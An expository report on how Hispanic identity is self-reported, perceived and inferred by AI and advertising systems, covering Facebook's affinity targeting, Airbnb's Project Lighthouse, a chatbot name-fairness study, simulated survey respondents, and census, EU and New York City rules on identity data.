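Pictures may not be worth adding even for overall accuracy. When Dasanaike gave Gemini 3.0 Flash only the names and cities of 1,000 of these officials, it labelled 90.4 percent correctly, more than the combination of names and pictures did. Gemini may have recalled some of them, since they are public figures. But its lead over BISG was smaller than among ordinary voters, whereas recall would tend to widen it.

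Lee and Velez took the "correct" answers from city websites, news articles, earlier research and lists kept by non-profit organisations, and paid annotators to fill the gaps. They acknowledge that the resulting answers rely heavily on how annotators perceived the officials. An annotator who looks up a councillor named Garcia sees the name as well as the face, and perceived identity depends on both, so it isn't surprising that surnames predict the annotator's answer.

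### Being Hispanic and looking Hispanic

Suppose a man with Mexican parents marks Hispanic on every form, but strangers take him for an Italian American. His answer is correct, and an annotator who reports that he looks White is also correct about how he looks to the annotator. Even a perfect face classifier of the FairFace kind would label him White, so improving a classifier's accuracy would not bring its label closer to his own answer.

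Health researchers have distinguished self-identified from perceived race for years. *Color disparities in cognitive aging among Puerto Ricans on the archipelago* separates racial identity (how people answer an open question), self-classification (the box they tick), observed race (what an interviewer or other observer records) and reflected race (what people believe others take them to be). A census answer is self-classification, and a FairFace label is observed race. SPD 15 accepts observed race only as a fallback.

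The sociologist Nancy López and her colleagues defined "street race," a form of reflected race, in *Whiteness Matters for Health* (2015) as how you believe other Americans would see your race if you were walking down the street. Their later article, *What's Your "Street Race"?*, used a 2015 survey that asked 1,197 Latinos about both their street race and how they usually classified themselves. Street race was associated with mental health but not physical health, and the reverse was true of self-classification.

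That is some evidence that the two questions measure different things. It doesn't show that being seen as Latino or Black harmed anyone's mental health, because poor mental health might also change how people think strangers see them. Other surveys have found weaker or more complicated links. In *The Enhanced Self-Reported Health Outcome Observed in Hispanics/Latinos*, Vargas, Sanchez and Kinlock found that Hispanics whom others take for White tend to rate their health higher, but that this depends on where they were born.

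*Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* uses the largest dataset here, covering 23,010 people in prisons and jails. After adjustment for other differences, those who identified as Latino had about 9 percent fewer chronic conditions than those who identified as White. Adding perceived race to the analysis narrowed the gap to 7 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. This small change is weak evidence that perception explains the gap. If most people who identify as Latino are also seen as Latino, the effects of identity and perception are hard to separate even in a sample this large.

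The UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute wants federal surveys to include a street-race question that would allow only one answer, although people could still mark several identities when describing themselves. An Afro-Latina who marks only Hispanic on a combined form could also report that strangers see her as Black. Her answer would be her estimate of how others see her, and it could be wrong.

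Confusing self-identified with perceived identity can distort an audit of an AI system. Mucher and colleagues gave image generators prompts including "a person with the last name" followed by a surname, classified the faces, and compared the results with census figures. The generated faces have only a perceived race, since there is nobody to ask, whereas the census figures come from people's own answers. Most real Garcias identify as Hispanic, but onlookers would take some of them for White or Black. A generator that depicted Garcias exactly as they look could therefore appear to produce too few Hispanics.

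### Why Airbnb measures perceived race

Perceived identity is more useful than self-identified identity for studying how strangers treat people. Edelman's *Discrimination Against Airbnb Guests* describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues sent booking requests to more than 6,000 hosts on the home-rental site from accounts that were identical except for the guests' names. Hosts were roughly 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively Black names than those with distinctively White ones. The guests were fictional and had no self-identified race, so the hosts could only have been reacting to the race they inferred.

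Airbnb started Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure such gaps among its real American guests. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company chose perceived race because discrimination generally results from one person's perception of another. An outside partner assigns each guest a race based on their profile photo and first name.

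The company tries not to learn any individual guest's label. It first makes the booking records less precise, so that several guests share each pattern of acceptances and rejections, and encrypts the link between records and accounts. After the partner has assigned the labels, the system changes some of them so that no group of matching records contains only one race. Someone who worked out a guest's group still couldn't be certain of the guest's label. These steps make the smallest change the system can reliably detect up to 20 percent larger, which a larger sample can offset.

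According to Fortune (2022), in a sample of 750,000 Airbnb requests from 2021, guests perceived as Latino succeeded in booking 93.4 percent of the time, compared with 94.1 percent for those perceived as White and 91.4 percent for those perceived as Black. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports higher rates for every group in 2023. The gap between Latino and White guests shrank from 0.7 percentage points to roughly half a point.

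These gaps do not directly measure prejudice. The booking rate includes reservations that don't need a host's approval and requests that hosts never answered. Airbnb had also found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, which make it easier to get a booking. A host who treats all guests without reviews the same way would still produce a gap.

Another difficulty is that the partner judges race from more information than the host normally has. To reduce bias, Airbnb had already stopped showing hosts a guest's photo until the booking was confirmed. A guest named Kevin may look Latino to the partner when the host has seen only "Kevin." A label based on the first name alone would be better for measuring what hosts do now. The photo is useful for checking whether hiding it has helped the guests it used to expose to bias.

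### Whose perception counts

Critics object that using perceived race as a label treats annotators' stereotypes as ground truth. If three annotators think that Latinos have brown skin and dark hair, they will label a blond Argentine and a Black Panamanian as not Latino, and a model trained on their labels will do the same for millions of faces.

This complaint is right about recording who is Hispanic, and it is a strong reason not to call FairFace labels "race" without a qualifier. It is much weaker when applied to measuring discrimination. A landlord who turns away people who look Latino is applying his own stereotype, so a study of his behaviour has to sort applicants as he would. If the study used the applicants' own answers instead, it would mix the people he turned away with people he never noticed were Hispanic.

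The objection still holds when the annotators' stereotypes differ from the landlord's. *Socially-assigned race and health*, a review of this research, asks whose perceptions matter and notes that surveys seldom ask about the perceiver's race. A worker in Manila and a landlord in Houston may well see the same face differently. An auditor could recruit annotators who resemble the decision-makers and show them only what the decision-makers see. The auditor could also keep the split in the annotators' votes. If four in ten see a woman as Latina, a label of 0.4 describes her situation better than a majority label of "White," because some landlords will see her as Latina and others as White.

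An invented example shows how the two targets give different results. Suppose 1,000 rental applicants identify as Hispanic, and landlords see 600 of them as Latino and 400 as White. The landlords accept 90 percent of applicants they see as Latino and 95 percent of those they see as White. The gap is 5 points by perceived identity but 3 by self-identification, because the Hispanic applicants' overall acceptance rate is 92 percent. The 5-point gap describes the landlords' behaviour, but a city council planning help for its Hispanic residents would want the 3-point gap, because it describes how much harder it is, on average, for someone who identifies as Hispanic to find a flat.

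Self-identification is also the right thing to measure when counting a population or studying what people do because of who they think they are. Lee and Velez cite research on whether minority legislators work harder for minority voters, which assumes that the legislators see themselves as members of the group. Self-identification is the right measure for auditing many automated decisions too. If a lender's software never receives a face or a name, nobody has perceived the applicant as Hispanic or not, and the auditor needs to find out how the software's rules affect Hispanic borrowers.

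To compare how landlords treat Black and White Hispanics, an auditor needs both the applicants' own answers about Hispanic origin and a record of how they look to landlords.

Sometimes an AI model views the faces, for instance when it screens rental applications with photographs attached. Human annotators are then the wrong people to judge perceived identity, because a model such as LaViDa-Dream might treat most Latino applicants as East Asian. An auditor can avoid labelling anyone by adapting Edelman's experiment, submitting the same application many times with different photographs and comparing the decisions.

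## What AI systems do with an inferred identity

From the mid-2010s until August 2020, Facebook let advertisers choose their audience by a Hispanic label it had inferred from people's behaviour. Facebook called the label an "ethnic affinity" and later a "multicultural affinity." Journalists, regulators and researchers examined the system for years, so the label can be traced from how it was inferred to the effects it had.

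### How Facebook sold a Hispanic audience

Facebook did not ask users for their race or ethnicity. Fortune (2016) reported that the company used their language, location and interests to place each user in one of four groups: African American, Asian American, Hispanic, or "non-multicultural" for everyone else. Some of the data, including purchase history and device usage, came from outside the app, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook limits ad targeting some marketers linked to race* (2020). Because each user was placed in only one group, an Afro-Latino could appear as Hispanic or African American but not both.

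Advertisers could then show each group something different. Black, White and Hispanic users saw different trailers for *Straight Outta Compton*, a film about a rap group. Facebook also divided the Hispanic audience by language. *So-Called “affinity” Marketing is Really Racial and Ethnic Profiling and Targeting*, from the digital privacy organisation CDD, reproduces sales material that offered more than 10 million Spanish-dominant, 9 million English-dominant and 7 million bilingual users. This division is more useful than the Hispanic label for placing an advertisement in Spanish, since millions of people with the label mostly used English.

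Facebook maintained that an affinity was not an identity. Its sales material described the Hispanic group as "not designed to identify people who are ethnically Hispanic," only people likely to respond well to Hispanic content. According to The Washington Times (2016), a representative said Facebook could likewise tell advertisers that people liked African American content but not that they were Black, because users had no way to state their race on the site. Yet the sales material also called the Hispanic audience the country's "most mobile and socially active group" and compared its size with the audiences of Hispanic television networks.

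### Affinity and identity compared

In *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Zang tested the label against North Carolina's voter file, which records voters' self-reported ethnicity. Zang uploaded separate lists of Hispanic and non-Hispanic voters and recorded how many people on each list an advertisement could reach, according to Facebook's planning tool. Zang then restricted the audience to people with the affinity label to find how many had it. The last column below is calculated from Zang's counts.

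| Targeting option | Hispanic voters with the label | Non-Hispanic voters with the label | Hispanic share of those with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hispanic (US – All)," January 2020 | 27.3% (15,000) | 0.5% (6,400) | 70% |
| "Hispanic American Culture," January 2021 | 9.8% (5,800) | 1.1% (16,000) | 27% |

In 2020, a Hispanic voter was about 55 times as likely as a non-Hispanic voter to have the Hispanic label, so the label distinguished Hispanic voters from others, whatever Facebook had designed it to do. The company's claim was closer to the truth for the African American label, which covered 43 percent of Black voters and 39 percent of White voters.

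The Hispanic label also missed almost three-quarters of Hispanic voters. It may have missed a smaller share of Hispanics as a whole, because a voter file leaves out noncitizen immigrants, who are more likely to use Facebook in Spanish.

A late 2018 survey reported in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) asked 963 Facebook users to open the page that listed their advertising categories and report what they found. Seventy-four percent had not known that the list existed. Facebook had assigned 21 percent of users a multicultural affinity, and for 43 percent of these it was Hispanic. Of everyone assigned an affinity, 60 percent said they felt a strong or fairly strong affinity for that group, and 37 percent said they did not. Fifty-seven percent said they belonged to the group, and 39 percent said they did not.

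The label fitted both questions about equally well. If it had measured taste rather than membership, it should have fitted the first much better than the second. The survey doesn't show how well the Hispanic label fitted on its own, because only about 87 people in the sample had it and the published figures combine them with the other groups.

### Who lost out

In October 2016, ProPublica bought an advertisement in Facebook's housing category and excluded everyone with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans housing advertisements that indicate a preference based on race or national origin, and a civil rights lawyer who saw the options called them "massively illegal." Facebook replied that excluding a group had legitimate uses, such as running a campaign in English without the Hispanic group to compare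 its performance with that of a campaign in Spanish.

That defence works for a soft drink, but people excluded from a housing advertisement don't know they missed a flat, so they can't complain. The harm also falls on whoever has the label, whatever their identity. If North Carolina was typical, about three in ten of the people such an advertisement excluded as Hispanic were not Hispanic. Most Hispanic users would still have seen it because Facebook had not labelled them, so a more accurate label would have excluded more Hispanic users.

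Facebook withdrew the category in stages. In November 2016, it announced that it would disable the category for housing, employment and credit advertisements (Egan, 2016, *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity*). A year later, ProPublica bought more housing advertisements that excluded these groups, as well as Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved each one within three minutes. Starting December 1, 2017, Facebook stopped letting advertisers exclude the affinity groups at all (Facebook, 2017, *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads*).

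In March 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits from civil rights groups and agreed to create a separate system with fewer targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. Nine days later, HUD (2019), the federal housing department, charged the company with discrimination. Fortune (2019) noted that the charge listed people "interested in Hispanic culture" among those advertisers had been able to exclude. Facebook retired the affinity groups in August 2020, a week after a news organisation asked about them, according to The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020).

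After Facebook removed the label, advertisers could still target Hispanic users. The replacement category, based on interest in Hispanic American culture, was a much poorer guide to who was Hispanic, as the table shows. But advertisers could also upload a list of customers and have Facebook find the 1 percent of American users who most resembled them. Zang tried this with a list of 10,000 Hispanic voters and compared the result with a separate sample that was half Hispanic. Of the people in the sample whom Facebook had picked, 71 percent were Hispanic in 2020 and 69 percent in 2021. Advertisers did not have to mention ethnicity to use this method, and one with few Hispanic customers could unintentionally get an audience with disproportionately few Hispanic people.

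For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook offered a version of its audience tool that ignored age, gender and ZIP code. Given a list of Hispanic voters with typically Hispanic names, this version produced an audience that was 47 percent Hispanic in 2020 and 82 percent Hispanic in 2021. An advertiser who relied on it to prevent discrimination could not have known which result to expect.

### What a Hispanic name changes in a chatbot's answers

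A chatbot can treat people differently by answering the same question in different ways. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) is an early large study of this from OpenAI. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15 percent of chats. The researchers drew on 1.1 million opening messages from real conversations and had the chatbot answer them as if the user had a different first name. They compared 80 Hispanic names, such as Yesenia and Eliseo, with White-sounding names of the same gender, such as Heather and Wyatt.

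The study treats Hispanic as one of four "races," alongside Asian, Black and White, and assigns each name to only one group. So it can't show how ChatGPT would treat an Afro-Latina named Yesenia if something besides her name suggested she was Black.

The most striking Hispanic example began with the message "getting started with Vicuna." ChatGPT told Eliseo about the vicuña, a South American relative of the llama, and told Wyatt about a markup language for documents. (Vicuna was also a language model, and the message came from a public collection of chats with such models, so the user may well have wanted neither.)

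A single pair like this proves little, because a chatbot can give different answers even to the same person. Suppose it chose the animal half the time for everyone. In a quarter of pairs, the Hispanic user would get the animal and the White user the software, and in another quarter the reverse would happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones, which gives zero in this example. If Hispanic users got the animal 60 percent of the time and White users 50 percent, the ordinary rate would be 30 percent and the reversed rate 20 percent, a net effect of 10 percentage points.

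The effects were tiny in ordinary chats. The researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, score 100,000 answers from GPT-4o mini for accuracy, clarity and other qualities, and found no significant difference between any of the four groups. There were small differences in style. GPT-4o rated answers to users with Hispanic names "more structured" in 50.8 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference, and slightly longer and more formal. Answers to users with Asian names differed similarly from those to users with White names. The differences may have arisen because the names are less common in English, rather than from anything the chatbot associated with Hispanics.

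The measurement of harmful stereotypes is harder to trust. The study found fewer of them by race than by gender in most subjects, and harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of answers to random messages. But GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. The table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

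| Model doing the rating | Gender | Asian–White | Black–White | Hispanic–White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used in the study) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

For Hispanic names, the correlation between Meta's Llama and people's judgments was twice that of GPT-4o. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that other companies' models did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did, but this holds only for the first three comparisons. The Hispanic figures rest on 43 pairs of answers, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, the study's finding of few harmful stereotypes is weakest for Hispanic names.

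Gender stereotypes were roughly twice as common when ChatGPT got the name from its memory of earlier chats as when it got the name from a profile. The profile came with an instruction to acknowledge it only when a request was directly related to it. The study can't show whether that instruction caused the difference, and it doesn't report the comparison for Hispanic names.

All these models are now old, and the study covered only first replies to English messages. Its comparisons by race varied only the name, but Kearney, Binns and Gal found that a user's wording can matter too. The OpenAI figures are therefore a poor estimate of the total difference between the answers Hispanic and White users get.

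### When using identity helps

In two of the three cases involving Hispanic names where GPT-4o's ratings differed most from those of the human raters, the user had asked which languages ChatGPT spoke. ChatGPT gave a user named Rocio a list that included Spanish and told a user named Jenna that it could communicate in English. GPT-4o rated this difference as almost certainly a harmful stereotype, but the human raters, on average, did not consider it one.

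Both views are understandable. Rocio may be glad to learn that she can write in Spanish. But the chatbot could speak Spanish with anyone, so Jenna got a worse answer. She may be Mexican American and have wanted to use Spanish with her grandmother. The helpful answer would have been to give both women the list, which would have required no guess about either of them.

Guessing a user's gender can cause the same problem in medicine. When a user named Stephanie asked ChatGPT what "RRSO" meant, it described an operation to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes to reduce the risk of cancer. When the user was named Robert, it offered three other meanings, including a radiation safety officer, and left out the operation. Guessing that Stephanie was a woman may have helped ChatGPT find the medical meaning, but Robert might have been asking because his wife was about to have the surgery.

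Eloundou and colleagues summarize the general argument on each side. A chatbot could ignore what names suggest because names are unreliable evidence of a person's group, or use it because doing so would, on average, make its answers more useful. How much more useful depends on how relevant the group is to the particular question.

Suppose a disease affects 12 percent of Hispanic adults and 8 percent of others (invented figures), and a user named Garcia asks about her risk. If there is a 90 percent chance that she is Hispanic, the best estimate of her risk is 11.6 percent, compared with 8 percent for someone known not to be Hispanic. A doctor might want to know about that difference. But learning that a parent has the disease, or seeing a recent test result, could change the estimate far more. The Hispanic average may also be wrong for her if the disease is common among Puerto Ricans and rare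 among Mexicans.

If a user says that her family is Mexican and asks whether that affects her health risks, information about people of Mexican origin is relevant. The chatbot stereotypes her when it treats a group average as a fact about her, for instance by assuming what she eats, or when it brings up her origins when they are irrelevant to her question. A chatbot that writes an essay about immigrant family life for Guadalupe Hernández makes both mistakes. She asked for help with a college application, and her name is no evidence that she wants to write about immigration or that anyone in her family immigrated recently.

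A useful check is to imagine giving the same answer to a user with a different name. If it would help both users equally, as the list of languages would, the name is a bad reason to give it to only one of them. If it would help only someone with a particular background, the chatbot needs better evidence of that background than a name.

### Simulated Hispanic respondents

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey participants, prompting a model to answer as a member of a group. Here they specify the identity in the prompt, and the model has to predict what such a person would say.

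Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people. Some people answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers collected 100 answers from each source to questions such as what it was like to belong to the group in American society. They then used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imagined ones.

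Each group had 24 comparisons on that question, six measures for each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as someone with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

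Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text, which seldom identifies its author's group. Someone who isn't blind may well have written a sentence containing the words "a blind person." White people rarely mention that they are White, so text that mentions being White often comes from people who aren't.

The study's 16 groups did not include Hispanics, and the results varied too much between groups to assume a figure for them. But the explanation suggests that a model asked to speak as "a Hispanic person" may draw on what journalists, marketers and officials write about Hispanics. Most Hispanic adults most often describe themselves by their country of origin or simply as American, so much of the text that uses the word "Hispanic" may come from those writers. Asking the model to speak as a Salvadoran might bring it closer to how Salvadorans talk about themselves.

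The second finding, that models make groups too uniform, probably does extend to Hispanics, because it held for nearly every group, model and measure. Where people's answers covered a range of five options, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Models learn to produce likely text, so they favour the most common view. Making GPT-4's output more random did not solve this, because its answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

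Giving the more common answer every time would be a serious fault in a survey of Hispanics. In Muñoz's survey, for example, Mexican Americans and Cuban Americans preferred different forms. A model with this fault would report near-unanimity and miss the disagreement that such a survey is meant to find. It could easily miss Afro-Latinos altogether, since they are a small share of the group.

Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the group's label with a name. Models' responses as "Darnell Pierre" were often closer to what Black men said about themselves than their responses as "a Black man," with some exceptions. This might work for a Mexican American named Hernández, but it is less promising for Afro-Latinos, whose surnames seldom distinguish them from other Latinos.

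The models in the study date from 2023, and newer ones may imitate people better. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as developers train models mainly to predict online text. They accept simulated answers for some purposes, such as testing a questionnaire before giving it to people or studying material that would distress human participants. People who later take a tested questionnaire can still reveal the simulation's mistakes, but they can't correct a simulation that replaces them.

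### Which word a model uses for the group

A chatbot that writes about this population also has to choose a name for it. Facebook and OpenAI both used "Hispanic" for their categories, the word most Hispanic adults prefer for the group, while Kärkkäinen and Joo used "Latino" for their face dataset. Developers chose these labels, and a model may use other words in its replies.

To find out which terms a model introduces itself, a researcher could ask questions that describe the group without naming it, such as what share of Americans with roots in Spanish-speaking countries own their homes, and count the terms in the answers. A raw count from ordinary chats would be misleading, because a model that writes "Latinx" after the user has done so is only repeating the user's term. If the model often introduced the word itself, it would be using a term that hardly anyone in the group prefers.

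A chatbot may have a better word than any of these for an individual user. If a user mentions that her parents came from El Salvador, the chatbot can write "Salvadoran," unless the system has already replaced that detail with the label "Hispanic" before replying.

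## Rules on asking about, inferring and reusing identity

The law can strongly protect the fact that someone is Hispanic in one record and barely protect it in another. An official who leaks that Guadalupe Hernández marked Hispanic on her census form can go to prison. But a company that infers from her name that she is probably Hispanic may be free to keep, act on and sell that guess, depending mostly on where she lives and what kind of company it is.

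### The promise behind a census answer

The promise of confidentiality is in Title 13 of the United States Code, which governs the census. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13*, officials may use a person's answers only for statistics, may not publish anything that identifies the person, and may let only sworn staff see individual forms. An employee who wrongly discloses an answer faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both.

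The bureau may also give other people and agencies copies of records and special tables. Another section of the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census* bars anyone from using these "to the detriment of any respondent," except to prosecute violations of census law.

SPD 15's warning against using its categories to decide who can join a federal programme is weaker. It carries no penalty, and Congress can pass laws that depart from it. The Small Business Administration presumed that Hispanic business owners were socially disadvantaged when it admitted firms to a contracting programme, until a federal court stopped the practice in 2023. Neither rule applies to labels that lenders or advertisers create themselves.

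### How the promise failed

In early 1942, as the army prepared to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, the Census Bureau told it how many of them lived on each block. Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the bureau from 1998 to 2001, says in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that this information "revealed no one's individual identity." But knowing which blocks to go to was enough for the army to round up a whole population.

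That March, Congress removed the protection for individuals too. The Second War Powers Act set aside the confidentiality of census records and let the Commerce Secretary give them to other agencies, according to a history of the law by the historian Anderson and the statistician Seltzer. They also found that the bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). In August 1943 the Secret Service, which was investigating reported threats to President Roosevelt, asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington. Census officials released the information seven days later, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. Seltzer took the speed as a sign that the officials had done this before.

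Fordham Now notes that the disclosure was legal because the wartime act permitted it. The act expired in 1947. People who filled in the 1940 census had relied on a promise of confidentiality that Congress withdrew two years later, and a future Congress could do the same to Title 13.

In the next well-known case, the bureau shared tables that contained no names. In August 2002 it gave the Customs Service a list of cities with at least 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry. In December 2003 it gave the Department of Homeland Security counts for each ZIP code, with separate figures for groups such as Egyptians, Iraqis and Lebanese. Customs officials said they wanted the figures to decide which airports needed signs in Arabic, but that does little to explain the ZIP code counts. After the tables became public in 2004, the bureau began requiring senior approval for requests of this kind.

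Title 13 protects a person's census answers but does not restrict what others infer from the published totals. BISG uses those totals, so a company can use it to estimate whether Guadalupe is Hispanic without seeing her census form or breaking census law.

The Trump administration's ban on the 2020 census's privacy protections affects these totals too. The bureau had added small random changes, called noise, to the totals so that nobody could use them to identify individuals. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reports that the bureau may have to publish fewer statistics without this method. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that these could include figures on race and ethnicity. Coarser tables would make it harder to pick out a Hispanic neighbourhood,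 and therefore to check whether a bank avoids lending there.

### Europe treats a guess as sensitive data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to restricting inferences about identity. Article 9 bans the processing of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin," along with data on health, religion and several other subjects, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the person's explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest.

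In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that "revealing" sensitive information includes revealing it indirectly. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because the name can indicate someone's sexual orientation. In a case involving Meta the next year, the court added that it doesn't matter whether the information revealed is correct. A company that wrongly labels a Filipina named Garcia as Latin American would therefore be handling sensitive data about her.

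Taken literally, the 2022 ruling could make almost any customer list sensitive, since so many surnames suggest an ethnic origin. The court has not gone that far, but a company that uses a classifier to find the Latin Americans on its customer list can't plausibly claim that the names don't reveal ethnic origin.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned the sale or use of systems that infer individuals' race from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image collections, so a developer may still check whether its training photographs include enough people of each group. Names are not biometric data, so only the GDPR would apply to BISG and to Dasanaike's experiments with Gemini.

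The ban mentions race but, unlike the GDPR, not ethnic origin, so the act's wording doesn't settle whether a "Latino" label is allowed. A seller of face classifiers could cite the 2020 census form to argue that it is. That argument looks weak, because the software sorts people by their looks whatever American officials call the categories, and Kärkkäinen and Joo called Latino a race when they built FairFace.

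These rules complicate efforts to make AI systems fairer, because testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, examines the AI Act's original solution, an exception for companies that build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, replaced that exception with a broader one, according to Fazlioglu in *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

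The new Article 4a, set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also covers companies that use high-risk systems and those that build or use other AI systems. They may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and only if they meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects people's identities, for instance by replacing names with codes.
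- Only authorised staff have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, in which an outside partner assigns a perceived race to each guest, would be hard to fit under the fourth condition. Under the deletion rule, a company that repeats its check a year later has to gather the data again. That costs money, but if the company asks people directly, it also picks up any answers that have changed.

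Article 4a doesn't specify whether companies should ask people for their ethnicity or infer it. Companies that infer it must still meet the conditions, because inferred ethnicity is also sensitive data under the court's rulings. For most AI systems, the article permits a bias check but doesn't require one. The duty to look for bias applies to high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the rules for those, so companies may collect the data well before they have to check for bias.

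In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the exception narrow and strictly necessary, according to National Law Review. The same omnibus added bans on AI-generated intimate images but did not change the ban on biometric sorting. A separate package would amend the GDPR, but it was still going through the EU legislature in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so it had not changed Article 9.

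### New York's hiring audits

Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use AI to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the software for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) prescribes the audit's calculation. For each group, the auditor finds the share of applicants whom the software selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share, which gives the impact ratio. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

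The groups come from the report that large employers file with the federal government. That report has one row for Hispanic or Latino, and every race is marked "Not Hispanic or Latino." Auditors must also divide these groups by sex, but they don't have to divide Hispanics by race. Suppose the software selects 180 of 360 White Hispanic applicants, 10 of 40 Black Hispanic applicants, and half of non-Hispanic White applicants, the group with the highest selection rate. The audit will show that the software selected 190 of 400 Hispanics, for an impact ratio of 0.95. The ratio for Black Hispanics, which the audit leaves out, is 0.5.

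The city's own worked example has a mistake in its Hispanic figures. One table shows the software selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, or 50 percent. The table that adds sex shows it selecting 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or 43.5 percent overall. The second table has 13 fewer applicants but 32 fewer selections, so leaving some people out can't explain the difference. The Hispanic impact ratio is 0.97 from the first table and 0.84 from the second. The numbers are invented, so the mistake harmed nobody, but it shows why it is useful to publish counts that readers can add up.

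The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, bars auditors from filling gaps with "imputed or inferred data." The federal report from which the city took its categories is less strict because it lets employers identify a worker's ethnicity by observation, as Gibson Dunn's *NYC’s Artificial Intelligence Law* points out.

As a result, many audits have large gaps in their demographic data. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83 percent, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data.

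Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing ethnicity data could matter. Suppose the software selected 200 of the 400 Hispanic applicants in an audit, and another 250 applicants gave no ethnicity. If all 250 were Hispanic and the software rejected every one, the Hispanic selection rate would be 200 out of 650, or 31 percent. If it selected every one, the rate would be 69 percent. If the selection rate for White applicants was 50 percent, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.62 to 1.38.

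On these assumptions, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants will not all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share was 28 percent.

Estimates from names could narrow these ranges, though they would have BISG's errors. The best reason to forbid such estimates is that employers would be guessing the ethnicity of applicants who had chosen not to give it. But the city allows invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and it sets no standards for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors using randomly generated scores, which don't show how the software treats anybody. Estimates from names with known error rates would be more informative.

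The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the state comptroller in December 2025. City officials had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

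### Washington stops looking at outcomes

American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of their group. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. A lender that rejects everyone with a short credit history might be liable for disparate impact even if it never considered ethnicity.

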